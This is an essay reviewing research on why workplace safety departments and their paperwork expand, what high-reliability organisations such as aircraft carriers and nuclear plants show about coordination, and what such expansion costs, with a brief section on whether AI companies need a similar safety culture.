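In *The System of Professions* (1988), written long before the work on safety clutter, the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a kind of work. A profession can claim a problem by redescribing it in terms of its own expertise. If lorry drivers are exhausted, an operations manager sees a bad roster and a doctor may see a sleep disorder. Once a safety professional calls it "fatigue risk", it needs a risk assessment, a procedure and a training course, all of which the safety department knows how to supply. On this account, a department that hands work back gives up control that a rival may take.

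A union representative told Lim and colleagues that safety and personnel departments produce "glossy procedures" to justify their existence. Union representatives have their own quarrels with those departments, so this is weak evidence about motives. Rae's explanation doesn't depend on ambition. As safety becomes a separate profession, its members have less say over which jobs the company takes on, what equipment it buys and who it hires, so they try to influence other people through systems and paperwork. Inquiries into disasters such as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia called for independent safety departments, and Rae suspects that independence strengthens this tendency. He calls the link to clutter tentative, since all of that paperwork could in principle be essential.

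Competition for territory explains some kinds of expansion much better than others. It could explain why a safety department wants responsibility for fatigue or stress. It doesn't explain why a general manager for safety would keep a Take 5 that he dislikes, or why the adviser at the solvents plant would want to spend 400 hours watching people open water pipes. Professions usually try to pass dull work down to others. It would be worth testing whether Abbott's mechanism is the main cause. If it were, safety functions should grow fastest where they have rivals for the work, such as the personnel, quality or environment departments, and safety staff should be glad to give up routine checks that carry no prestige.

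### The law and the fear of blame

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave American employers little guidance on how to show that they were complying. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with recommendations such as formal grievance procedures. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger argued that these procedures spread because professionals promoted them as protection against lawsuits, and that judges later accepted them as evidence of compliance. The regulated organisations had thus helped to decide what the law meant. In a 1992 paper, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger found that professional journals had greatly exaggerated the threat of lawsuits for wrongful dismissal.

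Safety law leaves similar gaps, because it often requires employers to do whatever is reasonably practicable. A union representative told Lim and colleagues that construction contractors write method statements for parking the car and walking to the gate, although the regulation requires them only for high-risk work. Many companies have told Rae that a regulator wanted some document when the regulator had told him directly that it didn't. He has also come across companies with a story about losing a court case because they lacked a particular form, although nobody who worked there had been involved in the case.

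There is decent evidence that people inside companies exaggerate what the law requires. The second half of Edelman's argument, that courts come to accept the exaggerated version, is doubtful for safety. According to Rae, an accident usually means the company has already failed to meet its legal duty, but a sincere attempt to manage safety may save it from prosecution. Evidence that staff filled in forms merely to cover themselves weakens the company's position. If inspectors and judges do see through such forms, legal advantage can't explain why the forms persist.

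Fear of blame might explain why a safety function's remit grows more easily than it shrinks. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations and the experts in them increasingly manage secondary risks, the risks to their own reputations when something goes wrong. For a safety adviser, the primary risk might be that a fitter gets burned, and the secondary risk is that he has to explain to an inquiry what he did to prevent it. A signed checklist can reduce the secondary risk without making the fitter any safer. Rae makes a related point about managers who write a risk assessment after they have made the decision. They say they need it for legal reasons, but he thinks they mostly want protection from criticism and from their own fear of having got it wrong.

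One regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies keep old policies because they fear being held to account if they change one and an incident follows. The plant manager has the same problem with the hazard form. This fear explains the asymmetry better than competition for territory or legal inflation does, because a person who removes a precaution is easier to identify than one who leaves it in place.

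One difficulty with Power's account is that paperwork can also create blame. A contractor in the same interviews said that if workers do a check but don't complete the record, the company has broken its own rules. A cool-headed manager who cared only about avoiding blame might therefore keep her rules short and few. Managers who add rules anyway either misjudge where the danger lies or get more relief from anxiety than protection from liability. If blame drives the growth, organisations that protect people who remove a rule in good faith should have fewer useless rules, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

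### Norwegian fish farms and cargo ships

Governments have tried to cut this kind of bureaucracy by writing fewer detailed rules. Under functional regulation, the state sets a goal, such as safe operation, and each company decides how to reach it and shows inspectors that it has a system for doing so. Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, in *How deregulation can become overregulation* (2020), studied two Norwegian industries that had been regulated this way since the late 1990s. From 2017 interviews with 35 employees of seven salmon-farming companies and ten navigators from six shipping companies, they found that internal rules had multiplied as the state prescribed less.

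They trace this to three mechanisms. The first is that companies had to turn practical, variable work into something an auditor could check on paper. Many shipping companies bought ready-made systems from consultants, often written for bigger vessels with more complicated jobs. One chief officer's ship had to replace its simple sheets with 23 binders.

Managers were also unsure how many procedures were enough, and feared being accused of having too few. An operational manager on a fish farm said that if something went wrong in a task without a procedure, "one gets hung". His colleagues received written instructions that only a licensed driver may drive a forklift.

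Audits then added more procedures. One auditor recorded a nonconformity (a formal finding of failure) against a ship for not planning each voyage, although all its voyages were the same. The company had to fix the failing to close the case, and the easiest way to do that is often to add another procedure.

Størkersen and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. For this paper they used only what people had said about excessive rules and left out their good experiences, so the material leans towards complaint. They also had no comparison industry where the state had kept its detailed rules. If companies in such an industry have produced just as many documents of their own, deregulation can't be the main cause. On the fish farms, insurers and private certifiers audited more often than the government did and demanded extra procedures, which they might have done under any kind of state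 regulation.

The interviews suggest that growth isn't inevitable. One fish-farming company had a simple system that its employees liked, so the regulations allowed one. The officer with the 23 binders said the crew had since shrunk the system. Another officer had thrown away many binders of meeting notes that existed only because of a company rule. The officers used the paperwork themselves and were in charge of part of the system on board, so they could cut it without first persuading a customer, an insurer and head office.

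### More hazards and higher expectations

Safety departments may do more simply because there is more to do, whereas the explanations above all treat growth as something that has gone wrong. Salmon farming has become one of Norway's largest industries. Its companies have merged and grown, and most now have at least a hundred employees, who operate boats and cranes at sites along the coast. A company like that needs to coordinate more of its work in writing than a family with two pens of fish does. One operational manager told Størkersen and colleagues that his company's equipment rules were much stricter than the government's and that this was best for the people who worked there.

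Public expectations can rise even when hazards don't. The fish farmers said that shareholders and the media watched them closely, and that the people around them expected good safety management. If society now tolerates fewer injuries than it did in 1980, a safety department ought to do more about each hazard. Some of the work that a foreman sees as clutter may be needed to meet a standard that most people support.

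This explanation accounts well for why companies add rules. Raheemy and colleagues, who held focus groups with 29 construction experts and spent about 200 hours on 11 sites, report that safety clutter often began as a solution to a safety problem. The explanation accounts much less well for why companies keep rules. If hazards and expectations were the only drivers, companies would drop rules when the hazard went away or a better control arrived, and the drivers' route form would have gone when the tracking system came in. Nor can the explanation account for documents that the public never sees and workers never open. Rae says that when researchers trace who opens a company's electronic safety manual, they find that it is mostly the safety department preparing for the auditors.

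The most plausible explanation is that different causes matter at different stages. A rule usually starts with a real hazard or accident. Auditors and exaggerated ideas about the law help spread it to other tasks, and fear of blame keeps it in place. Competition between professions probably matters most when an organisation is deciding who will be responsible for a new subject. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation, much of it by researchers already interested in safety clutter, so it supports the existence of these causes better than any ranking of them.

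### University ethics boards

People at American universities have had a similar argument about institutional review boards, the committees that review studies on people before they start. Since 1974, Congress has required universities that take federal money for such research to have one. It imposed the requirement after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

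*Mission Creep in the IRB World* (Gunsalus and colleagues, 2006) argued that the boards had moved far from that purpose. Boards built around medical experiments were now reviewing interviews, oral history and even journalism, much of which posed little risk. They were also focusing on documentation and neglecting difficult ethical questions. The paper blamed vague definitions of research and harm, together with universities' fear of federal sanctions. It argued for reform and didn't measure how many reviews were wasted.

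The boards have a good defence. In 2001 a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal regulators suspended most of the university's federally funded research on people. Research without drugs or needles can also do serious harm. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets, used their car number plates to trace their addresses, and interviewed them at home under a pretext. If exposed, the men could have lost their jobs and marriages or gone to prison. Researchers are poor judges of such risks in their own projects, and a board can't tell that a study is harmless without looking at it. Many boards also have quicker procedures for low-risk work.

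The comparison helps separate the explanations. Professors traditionally sit on these boards alongside their real jobs, so most of them have little to gain from expanding the boards' remit, though the permanent administrators may have more to gain. Vague law and fear of blame were both present, as they are in industry. If a board approves an interview study that goes badly, everyone will know which board approved it, but nobody records it when a historian gives up on a project because of the paperwork.

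Some of the work eventually ended when the federal government revised its rules. Since 2019, oral history, journalism and similar work about particular individuals have not counted as research under those rules. The revision also ended compulsory annual re-review for many low-risk studies. A university may still review more than the rules require, but it can no longer say that the government requires the extra review.

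## Do high-reliability organisations depend on a safety department?

High-reliability organisations run hazardous operations with far fewer serious failures than you would expect given the hazards. Aircraft carriers are one of the original examples. Someone on a carrier's deck may have two seconds to notice that a landing is going wrong, which leaves no time to ask a safety department. If high-reliability organisations manage without a busy safety department, other organisations may have given theirs too much to do.

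The idea of high-reliability organisations came from the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some technologies. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin wanted to know how some organisations that could easily have had such accidents had avoided them. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that they chose to study the US Navy's large carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They relied on intensive case studies because they didn't know enough about how these organisations worked to use formal interviews and questionnaires.

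### The flight deck

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent time aboard several aircraft carriers in port and at sea. As they expected of a military organisation, the ships often ran on formal orders, but not during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop all flying immediately, and had a duty to do so if he saw danger. His superiors might criticise his judgement later, but they wouldn't penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

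*High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) describes this pattern as "nested authority". People follow the hierarchy in routine conditions, but when the pace rises, whoever has the information and experience makes the decisions. The sailor on deck therefore has a decision right that most safety advisers lack, though a narrow one. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that low-ranking crew can abort a landing but can't order one.

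Planning the next day's flying was slower and involved more people. The planners had to balance missions against training, maintenance, weapons loading and the handling of aircraft on a crowded deck. Officers from the units concerned coordinated this among themselves, arguing it out in person and by telephone. Each resisted demands that would endanger his own unit and pressed the others for as much support as he could get. A senior officer stepped in with a direct order only when they deadlocked, which was rare.

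Their work also overlapped deliberately. A landing jet catches a cable with a hook, and four engines below deck control the cables. A separate team sets each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook, and too light a setting can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. Crews repeated the settings in two places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening. In April 1987 the *Enterprise* reached its 250,000th landing, or about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Nobody recorded the wrong settings that were corrected in time, so the number the listeners caught is unknown.

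The listeners were part of a constant conversation about what might be going wrong. Visitors heard it as chatter, but experienced crew reacted almost instantly to anything that didn't fit the routine. Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned habits like this into a theory of "mindful organising". As Dekker and colleagues summarise it, people look for failures even when things are going well, distrust simple explanations, keep track of operations as a whole, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise. They treat a small lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere. An organisation could do all of this with or without a safety department.

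Spare capacity made much of it possible. Units normally worked below their limits so that others could take over if one failed. Most officers and many senior sailors knew several jobs besides their own. The Navy had to build this capacity before anything went wrong, which mainly took training time. When it cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues judged the risks visibly higher.

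The researchers don't mention a safety department on any of the ships, though there may have been one. They explain that safety tasks are spread across the crew because space and posts are scarce at sea, and the Navy can't simply add departments as an organisation on land can. The carriers are therefore good evidence that operating staff can do a great deal of checking and coordinating, but not that they do it better than specialists would, since the Navy had little opportunity to use specialists instead.

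In air traffic control, too, the people doing the work watched over one another. La Porte and Paula Consolini described in a 1991 paper how colleagues gathered around a controller with heavy traffic and looked out for danger. But controllers also had help from decisions others had made long before the shift. The rules kept aircraft miles apart, so a controller usually had time to correct a mistake, and the system's designers had divided the airspace into sectors with carefully controlled handovers.

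### Diablo Canyon

The nuclear plant, by contrast, had more specialist units than any other organisation in the Berkeley project. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) reports on six months of fieldwork there from autumn 1989. About 125 people on the site worked in radiation protection, quality control, document control and similar units, more than a tenth of the production force of 1,100. Another 22 did related work at head office.

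Some of these specialists, such as members of the radiation protection unit, could stop a job during refuelling if they saw a dangerous practice, and were expected to do so. This took some courage, because every delay postponed the reactor's return to service, and each reactor earned about $2.4 million a day at full power.

The plant also had a specialist unit for coordination, the regulatory compliance group that federal rules required at every nuclear plant. The group ran the process of investigation and reporting, although La Porte and Thomas had at first assumed that its job was to make sure people complied. Its staff checked that each investigation included the right people and that reports took the right form and reached the regulator on time. The plant convened about 130 technical review groups a year to find out why something had gone wrong, drawing on people from all over the site.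 The compliance staff kept the process moving, but they didn't try to replace the engineers and maintenance workers who understood the equipment. Unlike the adviser who ended up allocating the crane at the solvents plant, the group had coordination in its remit and the staff to do it.

Paul Schulman, a political scientist on the same project, argued in 1993 that Diablo Canyon was reliable because people continually managed fluctuations in how they worked and how departments dealt with one another, rather than trying to make everything invariable. The plant nevertheless had more than 4,500 administrative and technical procedures by Schulman's count, and the number was growing by about 10 per cent a year. The plant's analysts sensibly assumed that any procedure might be flawed, but the fieldwork doesn't show which procedures the plant could have done without.

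It is also hard to know how much credit the specialists deserve. The federal regulator had two inspectors on site with the power to delay a restart, and it punished the plant much more severely for problems the inspectors found than for problems the plant reported itself. One radiation protection manager used to hand visiting inspectors a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and invite them to check his solutions. La Porte and Thomas think the engineers' professional pride mattered more from day to day than the threat of punishment. They could be right, but the plant had proud engineers, specialists, strict inspectors and generous budgets all at once, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at this plant alone.

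### Two ways to run an outage

*Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) comes closer to testing who should coordinate. It compares how two plants handled scheduled outages, when a plant shuts down a reactor for refuelling and repairs. Maintenance crews have hundreds of jobs to finish on a tight schedule, but operators have to keep some cooling functions available throughout, and their shift supervisors must authorise work on the equipment before it starts. The two groups therefore tend to annoy each other.

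At the plant Bourrier calls A1, a planning centre of almost 100 people worked between the two groups all year round. Its staff prepared the clearances that the shift supervisors authorised and updated a detailed schedule every day. Preparing for an outage took eighteen months, with teams of 20 to 30 people working on the parts most likely to cause delay, and managers froze the plan four months before the outage began. Workers could not alter a procedure that didn't fit the job, so engineers moved into the foremen's offices during outages to alter it quickly. Bourrier found very little friction between operators and maintenance crews.

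A2 had a planning service of 37 people, who drew up a daily plan but left operations and maintenance to negotiate directly. Both groups found this difficult but valued it. Foremen rewrote procedures with their crews when they needed to. If the equipment was important for safety, a committee of senior managers had to approve the change first, and the committee met every morning so that the work wouldn't wait long. A1 usually hired outside contractors to inspect finished work. At A2, a technician volunteered each week to inspect his colleagues' jobs, and for that week he answered to the head of quality control instead of his foreman.

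Bourrier judged both plants highly reliable. She didn't compare their accident rates, so her study can't establish that one system was safer, but it does show that reliable plants can coordinate in very different ways. Neither plant left coordination to safety staff. At A1, planners and schedulers handled it. At A2, the foremen and managers did it themselves, and the managers for nuclear safety and quality assurance sat on the morning committee.

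### When extra checks backfire

Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. In systems with both properties, Perrow argued, small failures will sometimes combine and spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Backups don't solve this, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

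The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence (probably a bear) and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the wrong alarm to ring, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

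Sagan later added that people may take less care when they know somebody else will check. This matters for any safety department that checks other people's work. Suppose a fitter at the solvents plant fails to notice a full pipe one time in 100, and the adviser who checks after him misses it one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in 1,000. But if the fitter relaxes because he expects the check, and starts to miss one full pipe in ten, both miss it one time in 100. The plant is then no safer than with a careful fitter working alone. If both rely on the same wrong drawing, the second check may achieve nothing.

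In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte replied to Sagan that the Berkeley researchers had described how certain organisations achieved unusually good records, and hadn't promised that anyone who copied them would avoid accidents. This is a fair defence, although it leaves the theory with less practical advice than its admirers might like. Dulac and colleagues accept most of what Perrow says about redundancy but think he gave up too soon. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify the equipment or put more slack between its parts. At the solvents plant, a drain that rarely blocks would protect the fitter without a second person standing beside him.

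### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Dulac and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that reliability and safety are different. Nancy Leveson, one of the three, has developed this argument over many years. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable components can still be unsafe. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent in 1999, the movement produced a false signal that the software treated as a touchdown. The software shut off the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed, even though the legs and the software had both worked as specified.

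Organisations can fail in the same way. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. According to the engineer Jens Rasmussen's analysis, which Dulac and colleagues use, none of them knew how their decisions would combine. Letting a sailor stop work when he sees danger does little good if nobody in his position can see it. Leveson instead proposes analysing the whole system from the top down, including its managers and its engineering, and looking for dangerous interactions as well as failed parts.

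Dulac and colleagues also argue that the Berkeley researchers studied easy cases. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately separated its parts. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert a landing. The space shuttle, by contrast, had to fly with thousands of unresolved problems that its engineers only partly understood.

This is a good point about carriers and air traffic control, but Dulac and colleagues leave Diablo Canyon off their list of the cases. Perrow classed nuclear plants as complex and tightly coupled. Diablo Canyon had been running for only about five years when the Berkeley team arrived, so its good record doesn't refute him, but its inclusion makes it harder to dismiss the whole project as a study of simple systems. The plant also had more specialists than the other organisations, so the flight deck may be a bad guide to how many safety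 staff a complicated plant needs. However, the regulator required some of Diablo Canyon's units, so their number doesn't prove that the technology made them necessary.

Dekker and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the Berkeley research, agree that safety isn't the same as reliability. They say the label "high reliability" came to fit the findings badly, because researchers were describing how people create safety through their daily practice. The dispute is therefore partly about a poorly chosen name. The Zeebrugge problem remains, because a crew can be thoroughly mindful of its own work and still know nothing about a decision someone made in the harbour office.

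### The trouble with studying successes

Roberts concedes that in most research in this field, researchers start by picking organisations they already consider reliable, or think should be. Critics such as the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins have complained that nobody agrees on what counts as a high-reliability organisation. One of Roberts's early tests was whether an organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but hadn't. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation that is still open would pass.

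If 90 per cent of hazardous organisations used constant cross-checks, and these made no difference to accidents, researchers who visited three successful organisations would still have about a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of finding cross-checks at all three. They might well conclude that cross-checks explained the success. To test that conclusion, they would need to visit comparable organisations that had failed.

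The Berkeley team also knew little about the history of the places it studied, and Roberts suspects that some of their practices no longer served any purpose. She tells a story, probably apocryphal, about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war recognised the drill for holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

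Bourrier's comparison partly avoids this problem, because one success without a feature shows that the feature isn't necessary. A2 managed without a large planning centre, and A1 without letting its workers take the initiative. If Bourrier is right that both were highly reliable, neither feature is necessary.

### What a coordinating safety department can learn

The adviser at the solvents plant should probably let maintenance and the contractors argue about the crane themselves. People on the carriers and at A2 negotiated directly, and presumably learned what the other units needed and where they were under strain. If the adviser negotiates for everyone, she may be the only one who learns this. The plant could choose a central coordinator instead, but A1 made that work with almost 100 people who had time for it and a clear remit. Its success doesn't show that a single adviser could do the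 same job between site walks.

The Zeebrugge case suggests that good local judgement won't reliably find the dangerous overlaps between crews, so the plant has more reason to leave her responsible for them. The shift supervisors should still be able to stop a job without waiting for her.

None of these researchers compared safety departments with planning offices, so it is unknown whether a safety department is better at finding such overlaps. They also didn't observe what happened when a reliable organisation cut its specialist units, or measure how much spare capacity was enough. The Navy's shortened preparation comes closest to testing either question, but it concerned only training time on one ship.

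### The argument about AI companies

Some people who worry about advanced AI have argued that the companies building it will need the same kind of culture as high-reliability organisations. One proposed route to safe AI is to use each generation of systems to help make the next one safe, and to stop if a new system looks too dangerous to run. These people doubt that a written plan to stop would be enough, because the warning signs may be subtle, a large project is hard to halt, and researchers who disagree with a pause can move to a competitor. They argue that engineers and managers throughout the company must see being ready to stop as part of their own jobs. Because such a culture takes years to build, they think a company should start well before its systems are dangerous.

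Sceptics reply that the comparison is poor. A carrier's crew repeats the same task thousands of times and usually sees a mistake within seconds, whereas AI researchers keep doing new things and may not discover a mistake for months. Checklists borrowed from aviation could become rituals that everyone learns to ignore. One suggestion is to study instead companies that design computer chips or driverless cars, where a separate team, often larger than the design team, hunts for faults before release. If these companies are the closer match, AI companies would need many more specialists than the carrier comparison implies, and would need them to spend their time looking for faults.

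## What does the expansion cost, and who pays?

When an adviser at the solvents plant took over the permits, the safety department's site walks fell from 40 hours a week to 15. The plant manager couldn't have learned this from the safety budget, which still listed the same salaries, training courses and software. At least five costs of expansion stay out of a budget like hers:

- Specialists have less time for hazards.
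- Everyone else spends time on the safety function's forms, meetings and courses.
- Work waits for somebody's approval.
- Line managers stop treating risks as their own.
- So many people share responsibility that nobody can say who holds it.

The evidence is weaker for the items towards the end of this list. Researchers have watched safety specialists at work, and building workers have told them how long the forms take and how long jobs wait. The claim that managers stop owning risks rests mostly on the opinions of experienced people. The best evidence about lost responsibility comes from an inquiry into one plane crash.

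### Specialists' displaced time

The 2019 ethnography by Provan and colleagues also suggests why the safety professionals they followed did so little to reduce risks directly. The professionals found it hard to change the physical workplace, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. They also didn't draw on safety science to guide their work.

The hours a safety adviser spends on paperwork are a loss only if he could otherwise have used them to do something about a hazard. If he drops ten hours of forms a week but managers still won't let him alter the equipment, he may just fill the time with other forms.

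The study can't show how many hours of hazard work these professionals had lost, because it followed them for only six months and they were already in their jobs when it began. It is good evidence that safety professionals can be busy without working on hazards, but much weaker evidence that they used to do more hazard work.

Coordination may also change what specialists are good at. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Benefactor or burden*, interviewed safety professionals at an energy company about how they saw themselves, and found contradictory demands, including a tension between interpersonal skill and technical knowledge. A chemist who spends three years settling disputes between departments probably gets better at that and worse at chemistry. If so, giving her back the time for technical work wouldn't immediately restore the expertise the company had lost. The interviews didn't test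 this, but a company could check how recently its specialists had done a technical analysis on their own.

A larger invented company designs chemical plants and employs 400 engineers and 20 safety specialists. Each specialist works 1,600 hours a year, so the company pays for 32,000 hours of specialist time. At first the specialists spend 20 per cent of that time on coordination, or 6,400 hours. Over a few years this rises to 50 per cent, or 16,000 hours. That leaves 9,600 fewer hours a year for their other work, equal to the annual hours of six specialists.

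The salary bill is the same as before. If the board had dismissed six of its 20 specialists, somebody would have asked how that would affect the risk, but nobody had to approve the change in how the specialists spent their time. The figure of 9,600 hours overstates the loss if some of the coordination uncovers hazards, as when a specialist notices that two teams have each assumed the other is fitting a relief valve.

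### Other people's time

The specialists need information to coordinate, so they ask each engineer to fill in a weekly form that takes half an hour. With 400 engineers and 46 working weeks, that comes to 9,200 hours a year (400 × 0.5 × 46), almost as much as the specialists' displaced time. The engineers charge this time to their projects, so nobody will recognise it as a cost of safety.

Half an hour a week is much less than some American building workers described to Raheemy and colleagues. One said that an online hazard analysis took 45 minutes because the system was confusing and many of its steps didn't apply to the job. Another had to complete four documents every morning, including a fall protection plan and a separate sheet for the harness, which took more than an hour and a half. If he does this five days a week for 46 weeks, it takes more than 345 hours a year, over a fifth of the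 time one of the invented specialists works.

Raheemy and colleagues studied safety clutter partly by following crews. In a pilot at two sites in Colorado, workers had trouble discussing clutter in the abstract, so a researcher stayed with crews for a whole shift. As they worked, the researcher asked who required each activity, what it was supposed to achieve and how long it took. The experts in the focus groups had 544 years of construction experience between them and met for three sessions of about seven hours each.

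They concluded that clutter is usually a feature of an activity and seldom the whole of it. A briefing on heat may be worth having, but one supervisor described a crew that sat through the same warning in three meetings on the same day, for the same task. They sort such features into 11 types. Nine are forms of "conditional clutter", which an organisation could fix by changing how it does the activity:

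- Excessive features include steps that are too complicated and meetings that repeat one another.
- Irrelevant features reach the wrong people, come at the wrong time or produce information that nobody uses. One participant received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many even to read.
- Inaccessible features hide useful information behind a bad connection, a crowded form or a badly organised archive.

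The other two types are "pure clutter". Better delivery can't make these activities useful, because either they rest on a false assumption or the work has since changed. One participant's induction, for example, still covered things that the job no longer involved.

It would therefore be wrong to count all 345 hours as waste. The fall protection plan may save the man's life, even if the separate harness sheet adds nothing. The study relied on participants to judge what was useful and didn't test whether any of the forms prevented injuries. The researchers also chose sites for their variety, so they can't say how common each kind of clutter is. The times come from individual workers' accounts, and workers probably remember their worst mornings more clearly than typical ones.

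The interviews show that forms and meetings take up supervisors' time. One field leader complained that the forms kept him away from the site. Another participant had a regular meeting at three o'clock, in the heat of the day, when he thought he should be outside checking on his crew. In such cases the company pays the supervisor's wages but loses his attention to the site. Raheemy and colleagues think this could weaken the control of dangerous work, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet established a direct link between safety clutter and serious injuries.

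Often one organisation asks for safety work and another has to do it. RMIT's *New Findings from SHINe*, a summary of interviews with contractors, clients, unions and regulators in Australian construction, says that clutter builds up through dealings between organisations. A client can ask for another document in one email, and the contractor then spends days on it or passes the request to a subcontractor. The client may eventually pay through higher bids, but bids don't list the document as a separate item, so the client never learns what the request cost.

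### Deloitte's $155 billion

Deloitte's *Get out of your own way* (2014) estimated that the rules Australian companies impose on themselves cost $155 billion a year. In his speech launching the report, the Treasurer divided the total into $21 billion to administer the rules and $134 billion to comply with them (Australian Treasury, 2014). Government rules cost another $94 billion. An article about the report for ANZ Bluenotes (2014), a bank's news site, claimed that one in 11 working Australians belonged to a "compliance sector".

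UNSW BusinessThink's *Tangled up in your own regulations* reports that middle managers and senior executives spent 8.9 hours a week complying with their organisations' own rules. The figure comes from a survey of businesses, not-for-profits and government agencies. It covers internal rules of every kind, including those on expense claims, so it doesn't show how much time went on safety rules. Most people would also struggle to say how many hours they spent following rules last week, and someone who resents a rule probably guesses high.

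A survey like this also can't show what people would do without the rules. A manager who checks invoices because a rule requires it would probably check some of them anyway, and the checks may catch fraud. Deloitte calculated that a 10 per cent saving on all this work, public and private, would be worth about 1.6 per cent of national income. That is true only if organisations can drop a tenth of the work without losing anything useful. Deloitte also sells advice to businesses, so it benefits from finding that they have an expensive problem.

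The split between the cost of administering rules and the cost of complying with them is more useful than the total. On Deloitte's figures, complying costs more than six times as much as administering. Safety rules may have a different ratio, and in the invented company the two amounts are nearly equal. But if complying with safety rules costs even twice as much as administering them, a manager who looks only at the safety department's budget misses most of the cost.

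### Delay

Suppose the invented company's specialists can review ten designs a week. In the simplest model of a queue, designs arrive at random, some take longer to review than others, and each waits its turn. The average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is then

average time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

If the engineers submit eight designs a week, a design takes an average of 1/(10 − 8) weeks, or half a week, to get through review. If they submit 9.5, it takes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two weeks. An increase of less than a fifth in the number of designs makes the average time four times as long. The review itself takes half a working day on average, so a design spends an average of nine and a half of those ten working days waiting.

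This happens because reviewers need spare time to clear the backlog after a busy week. At eight designs a week they are free a fifth of the time, so they soon catch up. At 9.5 they are free only a twentieth of the time, so one busy week can delay work for a month. A manager who sees idle reviewers may mistake this spare time for waste and give them something else to coordinate.

Coordination work that takes up reviewers' time can cause the same delay, even if the engineers submit no more designs than before. If eight designs arrive each week and coordination cuts the reviewers' capacity from 10 designs a week to 8.5, the average time a design spends in review, including waiting, rises from half a week to two weeks. If capacity falls to eight or lower, the backlog keeps growing.

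Real queues can behave better than this if designs arrive at regular intervals, reviewers work faster under pressure, or the department lets easy cases through quickly. But a queue can also get shorter because the company has stopped checking some of its work. For example, an engineer who expects a two-week wait may describe a new design as a small change to an old one so that it needs no review.

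Several approvals in a row cause delay even when nobody is overloaded. A participant told Raheemy and colleagues about a work permit that needed signatures from four departments, only one of which had any relevant oversight. If each takes half a week and they sign one after another, the permit takes two weeks. Another participant described a crew whose first meeting began at 6:25 and who started the job at 9:25, after two more meetings. For a crew of eight, that would be 24 hours of labour before the job began, though some of the discussion may have been useful.

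Delay is probably the easiest of the five costs to measure, because a company needs only the dates when people asked for a decision and when they got it. The building workers' accounts aren't measurements of this kind, and the queue is only a model. A company that collected the dates would still have to separate time spent reviewing from time spent waiting, since a three-week review is worth the time if it took that long because a specialist found a flaw, but not if the design sat in an inbox. Waiting may also create risk, because people who have lost two weeks are tempted to hurry.

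### Line managers who stop owning the risk

At the solvents plant, a shift supervisor who no longer writes permits may look less closely at the tanks, just as a fitter takes less care when he expects a second check. If every supervisor does this, the plant relies on one adviser who visits during the day to watch the tanks, instead of the supervisors who are there all night.

Consultants and executives often say that a separate safety role discourages everyone else from owning the risk. Long, in *‘Professional’ Challenges for the Safety ‘Industry’*, writes that several large organisations consulted him while they were merging the safety role into project management. They had found that the separate role had this effect, and one executive told him that safety doesn't work as a "bolt on". These organisations had already decided to make the change, so they were likely to give him reasons for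 it. Merging the roles may also save money, but a project manager may not be able to judge his own project's safety independently.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod, gave a similar warning to the oil and gas industry in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). He said that people are tempted to package risk neatly at a meeting and hand it back to the risk department "with a pat on the head and a thank you". He insisted that safety is everyone's personal responsibility, starting with the people at the top.

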